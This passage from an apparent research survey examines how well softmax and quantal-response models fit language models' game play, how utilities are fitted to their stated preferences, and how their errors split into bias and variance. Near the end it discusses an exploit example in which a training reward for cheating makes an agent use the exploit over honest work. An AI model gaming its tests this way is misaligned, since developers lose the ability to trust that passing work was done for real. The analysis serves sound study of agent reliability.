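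Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found more serious problems in their own earlier results. They had run 1,855 games among seven models and fitted QRE to some of them. A limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and the software had silently recorded a fixed action instead. This happened for 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves in a bluffing game. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they had reported a plausible fitted β of 1.10 for the same model, even though the software had supplied 1,498 of its 1,920 recorded moves.

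After the corrections, they could estimate β in the bluffing game for five models, with values from 0.53 for Claude Haiku to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. They then tested QRE against a baseline that assumes each model bluffs at its own fixed rate. The baseline predicted new choices as well as or better than every version of QRE they tried. This is a fairly direct failure of the softmax model at a finite β, since QRE uses payoffs and should predict better than a baseline that ignores them. However, the utilities used in the fit came from an earlier description of the game and did not match the payoffs the models played for, which may partly explain the failure.

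A softmax fit can make consistent behaviour look random, as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models cooperated in about 90% of valid responses, but the estimated β was 0, meaning random choice, for every model with usable data. The fitted utilities mostly favoured defection, and no positive β can make the lower-utility action more common, so the closest possible fit was an even split. The models may have valued cooperation more than the analyst assumed, or expected their opponents to reward it.

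Pechon-Elkins and Chun also warn that the fitted β depends on the sampling temperature, which was 1 throughout, and on the scale of the payoffs. Rewording the rules changed how often GPT-4o-mini bluffed, from 8% under the original description to 65–67% under two others, while Claude Haiku's rate stayed at 58–59% under all three. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore treat β as a summary of behaviour in one setting and draw no conclusions from it about how rational a model is.

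In Foster's data with k = 8, the six models chose top 95% to 99.7% of the time as row player when they reasoned first. People did so 96% of the time in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt. QRE predicts this own-payoff effect, but Nash equilibrium does not. However, a single β does not fit both roles well. Luna chose left 23.1% of the time as column player. If its opponent played as it does, its choices would require a β at least 2.6 times higher as row player than as column player.

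A fixed β per dollar also fails to fit these models' choices when the stakes rise, as it did for Laury and Holt's subjects. If beliefs stay the same, it predicts that a player who chooses an action 34% of the time will choose it only about 0.1% of the time when every prize is ten times larger. Foster found that multiplying the base prize by ten changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. This may be because the prizes were hypothetical.

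Language models' play has some regularities that a β cannot describe. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which repeated human experiments with language models, reports that models from the same family play alike. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* fits three versions of the softmax model to the same choices: one with fixed beliefs about the opponent, one with the consistent beliefs of QRE, and one in which players reason a few steps ahead. Comparing these versions can show whether a language model errs in its beliefs or in its choices, which a single fitted β would not reveal.

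### Utilities fitted to a model's answers

Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities from language models' choices instead of assuming payoffs. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which outcome the model would prefer. They then fitted a utility and a noise level to each outcome. They assumed normal noise, which predicts nearly the same choices as softmax when the two options are equally noisy.

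The larger models had very consistent preferences. A cycle occurs when a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If every preference were a coin flip, a quarter of all triples would contain a cycle, but for the largest models fewer than 1% did. Fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better for the larger models. In a separate test with open-ended questions, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This result links the utilities to a different kind of choice, although choosing an answer in conversation is very different from acting on it.

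The fitted noise is harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. If a model always picks x when x comes first but only 20% of the time when it comes second, most of the variation comes from the order of the options. However, the combined figure is 60%, which looks like a slight preference with a lot of random error. Foster found similar effects in current models when they answered immediately. Gemma 4 chose the first action on the list 78% of the time, and Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

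Combining answers from both orders of the options still makes sense for ranking outcomes, because a bias towards the first option then affects both outcomes equally. The sizes of the utilities are less reliable. Mazeika and colleagues use them to calculate, for example, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but that ratio depends on treating the variation in GPT-4o's answers as noise around a stable utility.

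### Random failures and steady ones

All these fits attribute unexplained behaviour to noise, so it matters whether capable agents fail at random. Hägele and colleagues measured this by asking models the same questions at least 30 times. They split each model's error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

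They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate.

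Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they stayed as incoherent or became more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer that minimizes a function in steps. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

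This is evidence against assuming that a more capable agent is just a softmax agent with a higher β and a fixed goal. It also gives some support for including noise in models of AI agents, since much of the error was random. But the noise grew with task length, so a β fitted to short tasks would overstate an agent's reliability on long ones. The tested models are no longer the most capable, and the trend with size was mixed even among them.

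For a single test that an agent passes with probability q, the average error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the average error, is therefore exactly q. An agent that fails once in ten attempts has an incoherence of 0.9, whatever the reason for the failure. If using the exploit counts as failure in the example with only honest work and the exploit, the incoherence is 0.99 at a training β of 0.5 and 0.04 at a training β of 2. The failures look almost purely random at the lower β and steady at the higher β, but a reward for cheating causes both.

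Which effects count as random also depends on what the researchers vary between attempts. For the science and general-knowledge questions, Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt each time, so any effect of those examples counts as variance. By this standard, a model that always picks the first option is incoherent if the order of the options changes between attempts and perfectly coherent if it does not. The distinction matters in practice because averaging many attempts at one prompt would remove sampling noise but not a bias towards the first option.

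In tests with o4-mini, averaging E answers reduced the variance in proportion to 1/E but left the bias unchanged. An agent that acts in the world often cannot average over attempts, because it cannot undo its actions and try again.

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers, where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. They distinguish bias that comes from failing to follow the training objective from bias that comes from the objective being wrong. If capability reduces the first kind of bias and the variance, they expect the second kind to dominate wherever developers have specified the objective badly. In the exploit example, more training would then make the agent's failures rarer only if the developer first corrected the tests.
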